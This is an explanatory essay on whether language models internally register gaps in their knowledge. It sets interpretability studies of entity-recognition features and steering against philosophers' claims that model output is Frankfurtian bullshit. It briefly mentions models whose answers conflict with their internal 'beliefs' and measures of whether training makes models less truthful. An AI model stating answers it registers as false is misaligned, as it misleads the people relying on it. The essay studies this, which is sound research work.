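# Do language models know when they do not know? Internal knowledge signals and the charge of indifference to truth

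## How does a language model come to state a false answer, and what are such answers called?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue, and it is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models answer many factual questions correctly, but they sometimes produce a specific, fluent answer that is made up, in the same tone as the correct ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

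Some philosophers argue that a language model has no concern for truth at all, so its output is what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, have found internal signals of whether a model recognises a name or is about to get a question wrong, and some of these signals affect whether it answers. It isn't obvious how these findings bear on the philosophers' argument. A model that checks its own knowledge sounds less indifferent to truth than one that doesn't, but it might sound worse if it answers even when the check indicates that it doesn't know.

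### From a question to the next word

Take the unfinished sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of", an example that Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings information from earlier tokens into later ones and is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It also has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. The network adds both results to what was already there:

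xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

Here x is the list of numbers for token i after layer ℓ, a is what attention adds, and m is what the MLP adds. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and the running sum across layers is called the residual stream. Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 2,048 numbers.

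After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 in Qwen3-1.7B). A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The software then either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

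The probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the question, so some token is always the most probable, even if Obama's name is replaced with one that nobody has ever had. Abstention here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, not refusing a harmful request. A model can abstain only by generating another string of tokens, which has to be more probable than any of the city names.

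The model's numerical settings come from pretraining, in which developers adjust them so that the model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text as well as possible. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which training minimises −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). This sum gets smaller as the model gives each token a higher probability based on the tokens before it. The sum has no term for truth, so true statements score well to the extent that people write them. Pretraining produces a base model, and further training to answer users turns it into an assistant.

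Kalai and colleagues think language models produce false answers because they are trained to fit the distribution of text. They reject the explanation that a model invents things because it must always predict a next word, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. They treat the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid when its probability under the model exceeds a threshold. They prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier mislabels statements, provided that possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays are a good example because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one and no pattern to learn from. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound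 would not apply to a model that always replied "I don't know", but such a model would be very bad at predicting text.

A language model always has a candidate answer available because it works by predicting the next word. Whether an assistant should give that answer or abstain depends on what the model has recalled.

### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of recall has three steps and comes largely from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 queries each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They disabled parts of the computation to see how the answers changed.

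Early layers add information about a named subject, so the hidden state at the last token of "Barack Obama" encodes many of his attributes, regardless of which one the question is about. Geva and colleagues observed this by converting intermediate hidden states into vocabulary scores, as if they came from the final layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling the early MLP sublayers cut the share of such related tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

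Attention then carries this material to the last position, where the model produces the next word. Blocking the last position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. The relation (in the Obama example, "was born in the city of") reaches the last position before the material about the name.

Late layers extract the one attribute that the question calls for. In the enriched hidden state of the name, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among all tokens, and extraction raised it to first. Carrying information to the last position and extracting the attribute overlap in practice, because attention does much of both. In GPT-2, an attention update to the last position already had the final answer as its top token in 68% of queries, compared with 31% for MLP updates.

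*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a version of this account as the standard one, though later work has found a more complicated process. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a name must pass through before a model can answer. In two 8-billion-parameter models, these sets often skipped layers, and most facts had at least one backup set, deeper and longer than the usual one. Questions tied to a date add another complication, since several answers may have been true at different times. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that models answer these questions through two parallel routes, one through the name and one directly from the date to the last position. The three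 steps are therefore best taken as a summary of where most of the processing happens.

All the queries in the Geva study had correct answers, so it doesn't show what happens when a model has no information about a name. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention sublayer, that respond to the relation and hardly at all to the name. A question about a birthplace makes them raise the scores of places in general, though this effect may be weaker in larger models. With a famous name, the enriched attributes can outweigh this effect, but an unknown name has few such attributes, so a plausible city may get the highest score. Cheang and colleagues give the example of "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model might complete with "Portland".

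### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Most of the evidence about internal signals comes from three methods. One is the probe, a small classifier that reads some property from a model's hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and labels each question by what the model went on to do, such as whether it answered wrongly. The researcher then fits a simple formula that predicts the label from the saved state, and tests it on new questions. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good score can mislead, because if most questions that mention 2025 get wrong answers, a probe can score well by picking up the date. Kazei therefore compares each probe with classifiers that see only the question's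 text and category, and credits the hidden state only with the improvement over them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a related safeguard, control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each hidden state x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ, where b is a fixed offset, each dⱼ is a direction and most of the weights aⱼ are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. A direction that tends to be active for one recognisable concept is called a feature. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature that was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues,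 2026) points out that the dictionary is not unique. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) adds that one concept can be split across several features, so an inactive feature does not prove that the information is missing.

Researchers steer a model by changing its hidden state to see how its behaviour changes. They add a direction d, multiplied by a chosen strength α, so that x becomes x + αd, or they remove the direction. If a model that would have answered now abstains, the direction has some influence on abstention. The changes can be crude; for example, Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of around twice the typical length of the hidden state. Steering also tends to affect other behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three open models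 and found significant side effects in 33 to 50% of the pairs they tested.

Steering is still needed, because a signal that a probe can read may play no part in what the model does. In the small networks studied in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe could read how deeply brackets were nested, yet deleting that information barely changed the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar in Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google. They ranked features by how closely they matched a truth probe, and again by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" reply depended on them. The top of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the replies, against 6% for an equally large set that ranked high only on the probe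 measure and 1% for random features.

Interventions can mislead too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a previously dormant path. Deleting a signal the model does use may also change nothing, because of backup paths like those Hochman and colleagues found. The best evidence for an internal check combines a readable signal with an intervention that has the predicted effect, and preferably some idea of the path between them.

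### Names for false answers

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It is more useful here to define a hallucination broadly, as a fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever its cause. The other terms imply more about the speaker, and any of them can apply to the same false sentence.

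Suppose Ilse Vandermoor, an invented sculptor, was born in Antwerp, but a museum visitor who asks about her hears, "She was born in Ghent."

If the museum's chatbot gives this reply, the reply is a hallucination, whether the chatbot garbled a web page or mixed up two sculptors.

A confabulation is an invented answer given as fact, with no outward sign that the speaker lacks the knowledge. The chatbot confabulates if it has no information about Vandermoor but produces "Ghent" as smoothly as it would give Rodin's birthplace. The term comes from medicine, where it is used for certain patients with brain damage. Some authors define it more narrowly. Kim and colleagues reserve it for confident errors that no rewording of the question corrects, and Kazei's definition requires that the model not recognise the answer as wrong. That requirement is better left out, because whether models recognise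 such errors is much of what is in dispute.

If a guide says "Ghent" because she read it in a misprinted catalogue and believes it, her statement is false, but it is an honest error rather than a lie. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying means telling another person something you believe is false, with the intention that they believe it. An art dealer is lying if he knows about Antwerp but says "Ghent" because a Ghent collector is about to buy.

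A donor giving a speech at the opening says that Vandermoor was born in Ghent because the mayor of Ghent is in the front row. He doesn't know where Vandermoor was born and doesn't care. His claim is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Bullshit doesn't require ignorance, though. Stokke and Fallis (2025) note in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* that a person can know a fact without caring about it, so a donor who knew the truth and made the same speech could be both lying and bullshitting.

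Applying the last three terms to the chatbot requires some view of what, if anything, stands in for its beliefs and concerns. The same difficulty affects an earlier distinction, cited in *HACK* (2025), between a model that is merely wrong and a dishonest one whose answer conflicts with its internal "beliefs" (scare quotes in the original). *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by contrast, counts hallucination as a form of bullshit. This seems hasty, because the donor and the guide with the bad catalogue can say the same false thing.

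### Knowledge checks and truth checks

A careful guide who is asked about Vandermoor might stop before answering because she notices that she knows nothing about the sculptor, or because "Ghent" comes to mind and strikes her as wrong. The equivalent of the first in a model is a knowledge check, an internal process that registers whether the model can recall an answer and affects whether it gives one. The equivalent of the second is a truth check, which registers whether a particular candidate answer is true and affects whether the model gives it. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found may be part of a knowledge check.

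A knowledge check and a truth check can give different results. A knowledge check could stop the answer "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, because the model has little to recall about her. It would probably miss "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", another of Cheang and colleagues' examples, which only a truth check would catch. Obama's name is familiar and his link to Chicago is strong, so the model produces the false answer through much the same recall process as a true one. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect recall. If they are right, a signal that seems to track truth may often track familiarity instead.

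Both definitions require a process that registers something and affects the answer. When a model invents an answer, this process may have registered the wrong thing, it may not exist, or it may have correctly registered the gap in the model's knowledge but had too little influence on what the model said. The donor at the museum, unlike the guide with the misprinted catalogue, most resembles the last case. Which of these explains a model's invented answers?

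## What is the argument that language models are indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers think that a language model is in the donor's position whenever it answers a question, even when the answer is right. Their argument starts from Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay republished as a short book in 2005.

### Liars and bullshitters

Frankfurt explains bullshit by comparing it with lying. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he needs to choose something that he believes is false and that fits with his listener's other beliefs. The art dealer who says "Ghent" has to keep Antwerp in mind. A bullshitter pays attention to the facts only as far as they help him get away with what he says. Frankfurt adds that most people treat the falsity of a statement as a reason not to make it, though often a weak one, while someone who loves lying for its own sake treats it as a reason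 to go ahead. A bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way.

This means that bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is fake only because of how it was made. If Vandermoor had been born in Ghent, the donor's remark would have been true but still bullshit. Frankfurt adds that bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they know nothing about. A chatbot that has to answer every question is in much the same situation.

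Frankfurt's essay contains two accounts of what makes something bullshit, and they don't fit together well. The first is negative, and says that the essence of bullshit is a lack of concern with truth, an "indifference to how things really are". His main example is Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out and told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. By her account, Wittgenstein was disgusted, because she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt finds this reaction absurd, but he thinks Wittgenstein's underlying complaint was that Pascal wasn't even trying to describe her feelings accurately.

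Later in the essay, Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter must be trying to deceive his audience about what he is up to, by passing himself off as someone trying to tell the truth. Pascal hardly fits this description, since she wasn't hiding anything from Wittgenstein. But without this condition, it is harder to exclude what Frankfurt calls "bull sessions", in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex and nobody assumes that they mean what they say. This talk is also partly free of concern for truth, but Frankfurt doesn't count it as bullshit because nobody is pretending otherwise.

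### From prediction to bullshit

University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's analysis to language models in "ChatGPT is bullshit", published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024. Times Higher Education reported soon afterwards that people had read it more than 400,000 times.

They deal with the tension in Frankfurt's essay by dividing bullshit into two kinds. Bullshit in general has to meet only his negative condition. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his or her agenda, and soft bullshit if there is no such intention. Their argument that language models produce at least soft bullshit runs roughly as follows:

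1. Developers build language models to produce convincing, human-like text by predicting likely continuations. They do not build them to represent the world.
2. If a model has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If a model does have intentions, they come from its design, so it aims to be convincing and not to be accurate.
4. Either way, the model has no concern for whether its output is true.
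5. Text that looks like a set of factual claims, but comes from a source with no concern for whether they are true, is bullshit.
6. So a language model's output is at least soft bullshit, whether it is true or false.

One objection is that true sentences are often the most likely continuations. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept this, but reply that human bullshitters are also right more often than chance, and that a bit of truth makes bullshit more convincing. They argue that a model connected to a database or a search engine likewise uses whatever it retrieves to make its text more convincing, and that it may garble the query. Their examples of failure come from 2023 systems, such as a version of ChatGPT that improved only moderately at simple mathematics with the help of the Wolfram Alpha software. However, their argument is about what the system is for, so it could still hold if the error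 rate fell a lot.

Step 2 may apply too broadly, since a rock has no intention to convey truths either. The three philosophers answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful text and seems to make statements independently of its users and designers. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the term "soft bullshit" with little content. The donor could have cared about Vandermoor's birthplace and didn't, but if a model has no intentions, calling it indifferent means only that it has no attitudes at all, including concern for truth.

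### Hard bullshit and the word "hallucination"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are less sure that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires something like an intention to mislead. They suggest two ways it might have one. The first starts from its training, which resembles artificial selection. Some philosophers hold that selection gives a thing a function, and that functions are directed at goals in the same way intentions are. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, then it is directed at seeming like a speaker with beliefs and aims, and this would mislead people about its agenda.

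The second comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommended describing a complicated system as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps to predict what it will do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that we will predict ChatGPT's behaviour badly if we assume it wants to tell the truth, and will anticipate its mistakes better if we treat it as trying to pass for a person. This is hard to reconcile with assistants that readily tell users they are AI systems. It is also a claim about prediction, so it might not hold for newer models.

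They also argue that even if the model intends nothing, a student who hands in a ChatGPT essay wants the reader to think that an attentive person wrote it, and so misleads the reader about how it was produced. The linguist Mark Liberman reached a similar view in a 2024 blog post, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, where he called such systems "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". This version is easier to defend, but it covers only cases where a person misleads someone, so it doesn't apply when a museum visitor asks a chatbot a sincere question and gets an invented birthplace.

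The three philosophers want "bullshit" to replace "hallucination" because hallucination is a faulty perceptual experience, and a language model perceives nothing. They also worry that the word encourages people to blame the model instead of its makers, and that by treating the problem as misperception, it wrongly suggests that better inputs would fix it. They reject "confabulation" as well, because it implies that a model normally reports what it remembers and gives false answers only when it fills a gap. They hold that a model generates true and false answers by the same process.

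The complaint about perception has little force if "hallucination" is defined broadly, without implying a cause. The complaint about confabulation is more interesting. Every answer does come from next-token prediction, but each prediction involves so much computation that the model could still reach different answers in different ways. It might predict "Paris" by recalling a fact about France and "Portland" by falling back on a typical American city, and researchers can investigate whether it does.

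### Does anything check the text?

In July 2024, the same three philosophers restated their case for a wider audience in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American. They illustrate the problem with the term "hallucination" through Macbeth, who sees a dagger in the air because his usually reliable eyesight has failed him. They argue that ChatGPT has no comparable capacity that could fail. They also say that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true", and that there is little reason to think the outputs are connected to any internal representation.

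These are factual claims about what happens inside a model, and the authors infer them from how such models are trained and how they generate text. The inference is weak because training a network to predict the next word doesn't determine what methods it develops for doing so. A network that predicts encyclopaedia articles, exam answers and corrections of other people's mistakes might do better if it kept track of which statements are true, or of which subjects it has any information about. It might also get by without doing either. The journal article is more cautious on this point, since its authors acknowledge that machine learning produced ChatGPT's algorithm and that the details of how it works are unknown.

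The charge of indifference would be much easier to defend if a model, unlike the donor, had no internal process that detected gaps in its knowledge.

### Does indifference require a mind?

Several critics reply that the word "indifferent" doesn't apply to language models. A column in KMWorld, a trade magazine, argues that only something able to regard the truth can disregard it. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* likewise objects that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents and that ChatGPT isn't one. This reply works against anyone who thinks of the model as a machine version of the donor. It is weaker against the charge of soft bullshit, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater define as requiring only a lack of concern for truth. No experiment on a model could settle the remaining disagreement, which is over whether to use the same word for a lack of concern as for an attitude.

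Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that a lack of concern for truth can't be enough to make speech bullshit. An actor rehearsing a script and a singer are both indifferent to whether their words are true, but neither is bullshitting. Routledge thinks they lack an ulterior motive pursued without regard for truth, and that chatbots lack one too. The examples show that Frankfurt's negative condition needs some addition, though it may not have to be a motive. It could be that the audience takes the words as information, as the museum visitor does with "She was born in Ghent" and a theatre audience does not with an actor's lines.

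Routledge also objects that models track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. This counts against the claim that a model's output has no connection with truth, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater already allow for accuracy above chance. Such accuracy doesn't require a concern for truth, just as a compass is useful because it is reliable, without any concern for where north is.

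A better objection to step 3 adapts an example that *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) uses against a stricter version of Frankfurt's view. Suppose a student gives correct answers in an exam but cares more about the grade than about the truth. It would be strange to call these answers bullshit. So a speaker can want the truth only as a means to something else and still not be bullshitting. If the same is true of models, aiming to produce convincing text is compatible with a concern for accuracy, since a careful reader is hard to convince with false statements. The strength of this objection depends on what training rewards, and *Machine Bullshit* proposed a "Bullshit Index" to measure whether such rewards make models less truthful.

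### Fisher's test

The philosopher Sarah Fisher takes a middle position. She agrees that Frankfurt's account doesn't transfer directly, because a thing without intentions may not count as saying anything. Wind in the trees that makes a "shhh" sound isn't telling anyone to be quiet. But a chatbot's output serves as an answer in a conversation, and its makers designed it to do so. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning mental states, as issuing a statement in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether the statement is true. The restriction to fact-seeking prompts addresses the case of Routledge's actor, since someone who asks for a story isn't looking for information.

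On this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It gave a detailed account of an accident at a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying that there was no known incident like this. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had started to check its answers, but she didn't know the cause. Extra training in how to respond to false premises could have had the same effect.

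Fisher describes several checks that would be enough to keep a model from bullshitting. Software could compare a draft answer with reference texts before the user sees it, or the model could pass a question to a search engine or a calculator program. The answer doesn't have to be true, and the sources don't have to be good, because people who repeat what they read in a bad source, like the guide with the misprinted catalogue, aren't bullshitting either.

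All of Fisher's examples involve outside sources or additional software. She assumes that, "as far as we know", next-word generation by the model alone includes no assessment of truth. Like Hicks, Humphries and Slater, she relies on an empirical premise, but her definition makes it much clearer what would change the verdict. A truth check inside the model would seem to change it. A knowledge check is a harder case, because it doesn't assess the answer itself.

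### Judging the output instead

Cova thinks the accounts so far are mistaken to look at how a statement came about. His opening example is a dish of fish and potatoes that a French menu might call a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". The name is bullshit, but whoever wrote it took care that it matched the food. Cova proposes that a claim is bullshit when it appears to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked into it would find that its contribution is much less interesting. Such a person needs only common knowledge, a grasp of the terms and a willingness to look up what is easy to find.

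This approach goes back to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wanted a definition that would cover the obscure writing of some French Marxists, even when they were honest. Cohen called a text bullshit if nobody could make it clear without turning it into something else. According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen hadn't said what "clear" meant, and that a text may seem obscure at first because it is original. Cova's definition avoids the first objection because it doesn't use clarity as the test, but he admits that it relies on an intuitive idea of what is interesting.

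Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, applies this approach to language models and concludes that only some of their outputs are bullshit. He builds on a 2025 critique by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan. As Wyatt reports, they object that some models have had extra training for correctness and appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading. They also object that the view of Hicks, Humphries and Slater makes everything a model produces bullshit, including its most useful work. Wyatt compares a ChatGPT list of five nonexistent philosophy articles with a report from Claude that finds real flaws in a draft paper. He thinks people would naturally call the first bullshit but not the second.

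Wyatt's own definition is simpler than Cova's. A statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model represents truth, checks its answers or has a mind. The model's internal processes only help explain how often it produces bullshit. Wyatt imagines a model that has learned only about recent medicine and been trained to answer every question. This model is disposed to produce bullshit if someone asks when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born, whereas a model that answered only when it had the information would not be.

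But Wyatt's definition gives odd results in the museum example. The guide's honest mistake doesn't help the visitor find out where Vandermoor was born, so it seems to count as bullshit. If the donor happened to be right, his remark would help, so it wouldn't count. Frankfurt would say the opposite in both cases. Wyatt's definition may be a good test of whether an answer is worth having, but it can't distinguish a speaker whose check has failed from one who doesn't care about the truth.

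### Which premises can internal evidence test?

The argument that language models are indifferent to truth combines claims about how the models work with claims about what words mean. Examining a model's internals could refute only the claims about how it works.

| Premise | Could internal evidence refute it? |
|---|---|
| Developers build models to be convincing, not to represent the world. | No. This depends on what developers aim for and how they train models. |
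| Nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. | Yes. A working truth check would refute it. |
| A model's outputs are not connected to any internal representation of the world. | Yes. Researchers would need to find such a representation and show that changing it changes the answers. |
| True and false answers come from the same process. | Yes, if invented answers turn out to involve different internal steps from recalled ones. |
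| If a model has aims, they are to convince and not to be accurate. | Partly. A model that held back answers it registered as false would be evidence against this, but people could still disagree about what counts as an aim. |
| A thing with no intentions is indifferent to truth. | No. This is about the meaning of "indifferent". |
| Bullshit does not require an intention to mislead. | No. This is about the meaning of "bullshit". |
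| A statement is bullshit if it contributes nothing to the inquiry. | No. Internal processes are irrelevant to this definition. |

Interpretability research would not undermine an argument that relies only on the premises about meaning. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater also rely on the claim that nothing checks the text, and so does Fisher when she says that models bullshit by default. Taken literally, that claim could still be true if researchers found a knowledge check, because a process that stops a model from talking about an unfamiliar person doesn't assess whether any particular statement is true. Such a process would, however, count against the broader view that models produce plausible text whether or not they have any information to go on.

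## Do models represent whether they recognise the thing they are asked about?

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states differ between names it can recall facts about and names it can't. They sorted tens of thousands of names by testing the model on them, searched for features that matched the sorting, and steered with those features to see whether the model became more or less willing to answer. Their study is the main evidence for a knowledge check in small open models. Later experiments have reproduced its central results but suggest that the features have less effect in ordinary use than the steering made it seem.

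### Sorting names into known and unknown

The names came from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and covered 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. The researchers turned facts from it into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and checked whether the model completed them correctly. They used birthplaces, birth dates and teams for players, and artist, album, year and genre for songs. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and 9B (about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and repeated much of the analysis on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

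Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. The labels depend on the model, so the same song could be known to one model and unknown to another. They acknowledge that the labels are also noisy. A model might guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or have plenty of information about a song but miss the few facts on the list.

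### Finding the features

The researchers then recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name. In the sentence about *12 Angry Men*, the model has read the title by that point, but not the words "was directed by". A feature active there can reflect whether the model recognises the film, but not whether it can recall the director.

They gave each feature a separation score. For unknown names, this is the share of unknown names on which the feature is active minus the share of known names on which it is active:

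s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

A feature that is active on 90 of 100 unknown names and 5 of 100 known ones scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 for unknown names. The score for known names reverses the subtraction.

Some features might work for players but not for songs, so the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types (players, films, cities and songs). They also discarded features active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. The top-ranked feature of each kind became that model's "known-entity" or "unknown-entity" feature.

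In all three models, the features that worked best across all four types were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, separation rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. This fits the account of recall in which early layers add information about a name, since a signal of how much the model has found could hardly come before that.

The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on three invented entities: the player "Wilson Brown", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The known-entity feature was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". All the words in "20 Angry Men" are common, so the unknown-entity feature can't be responding only to strange spelling.

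Token predictability explains little of what the entity-recognition features do. The unknown-entity feature could have been responding to tokens that are hard to predict, since "Submarine" is an easy guess after "Yellow" in a sentence about the Beatles, but not after "Turquoise". Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large sample of web text by comparing each feature's activity with the probability that the model had given to the token. The highest correlation in any of the three models was 0.067, although tokens that activated the unknown-entity feature did tend to be somewhat less predictable than average.

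Another check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models should not recognise.

| Model | Songs that activated the unknown-entity feature | Songs that activated the known-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference was in the expected direction in every model, but in the two Gemma models the unknown-entity feature was inactive on almost half of the songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, for instance because an older song has the same name. Even so, a model that abstained only when this feature was active would probably answer questions about many songs it has no information about.

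### Steering the assistant

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the assistant versions of the models full questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" For each type of name, they asked 100 questions about unknown examples. They counted a reply as an abstention if it contained any of a set of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information.

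Gemma 2 2B abstained on some of these questions without steering. Adding the unknown-entity feature at the last token of the name and at the markers that end the user's turn made it abstain on almost all of them, for all four types. Editing the model's weights so that no layer could write along that feature's direction sharply reduced abstention. Adding the known-entity feature reduced it slightly. The control repeated the steering with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

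Gemma 2 2B normally gives Akron, Ohio, as LeBron James's birthplace. When Ferrando and colleagues steered it by adding the unknown-entity feature, it responded that it couldn't provide personal details like birthplaces. The model normally abstains when asked for Wilson Brown's date of birth, but when they added the known-entity feature, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

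Steering added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, and its effects were uneven. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B made up the answer "Berlin, Germany" without steering. At strengths from 200 to 400 it abstained, but at 500 it replied that the question seemed to be about a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 its output made little sense. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama, adding the known-entity feature did not reduce abstention.

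The researchers found the features with sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, but the same features changed how often the assistant abstained. Google's training of the Gemma 2 assistants included examples that encourage abstention. This training seems to have connected abstention to a signal the base model already had, instead of creating a new one. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) likewise reports that a related signal, for single facts, appears very early in training.

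If so, learning to predict text was enough to produce a signal of recognition. Hicks, Humphries and Slater infer from how models are trained that nothing inside them checks the text, and this signal would make that inference harder to support. But a model could have the signal without using it to avoid false statements, and the study does not show that the base model used it that way.

### What else the features affect

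The features also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues studied two attention heads (in layers 18 and 20) that extract facts about a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these heads promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity feature to an unknown name increased it.

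To compare the average effect on attention with that of ten random features, the researchers used much weaker pushes than before (a strength of 100 in the Gemma models instead of 400 to 550). The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one of the ten in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten.

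This suggests that the unknown-entity feature does more than check whether the model recognises a name. It seems to make the model retrieve less about the name and make an assistant more likely to abstain. In a base model that seldom abstains, retrieving less might make confabulation more likely, because the model would fall back on a generic guess such as "Portland".

The features had little effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B questions of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No". "Yes" scored higher even for unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity feature to known names made "Yes" less likely. Adding the known-entity feature to unknown names, which can make the model invent a birthday for Wilson Brown, made "Yes" only slightly more likely.

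### A separate feature for uncertainty

Recognising a name doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They excluded questions the assistant declined to answer and examined the hidden state at a marker between the question and the reply, where the model may gather information about the whole question. They scored each feature by dividing the difference in its average activity between right and wrong answers by the standard error of that difference. As before, they preferred features that did well on every type of name.

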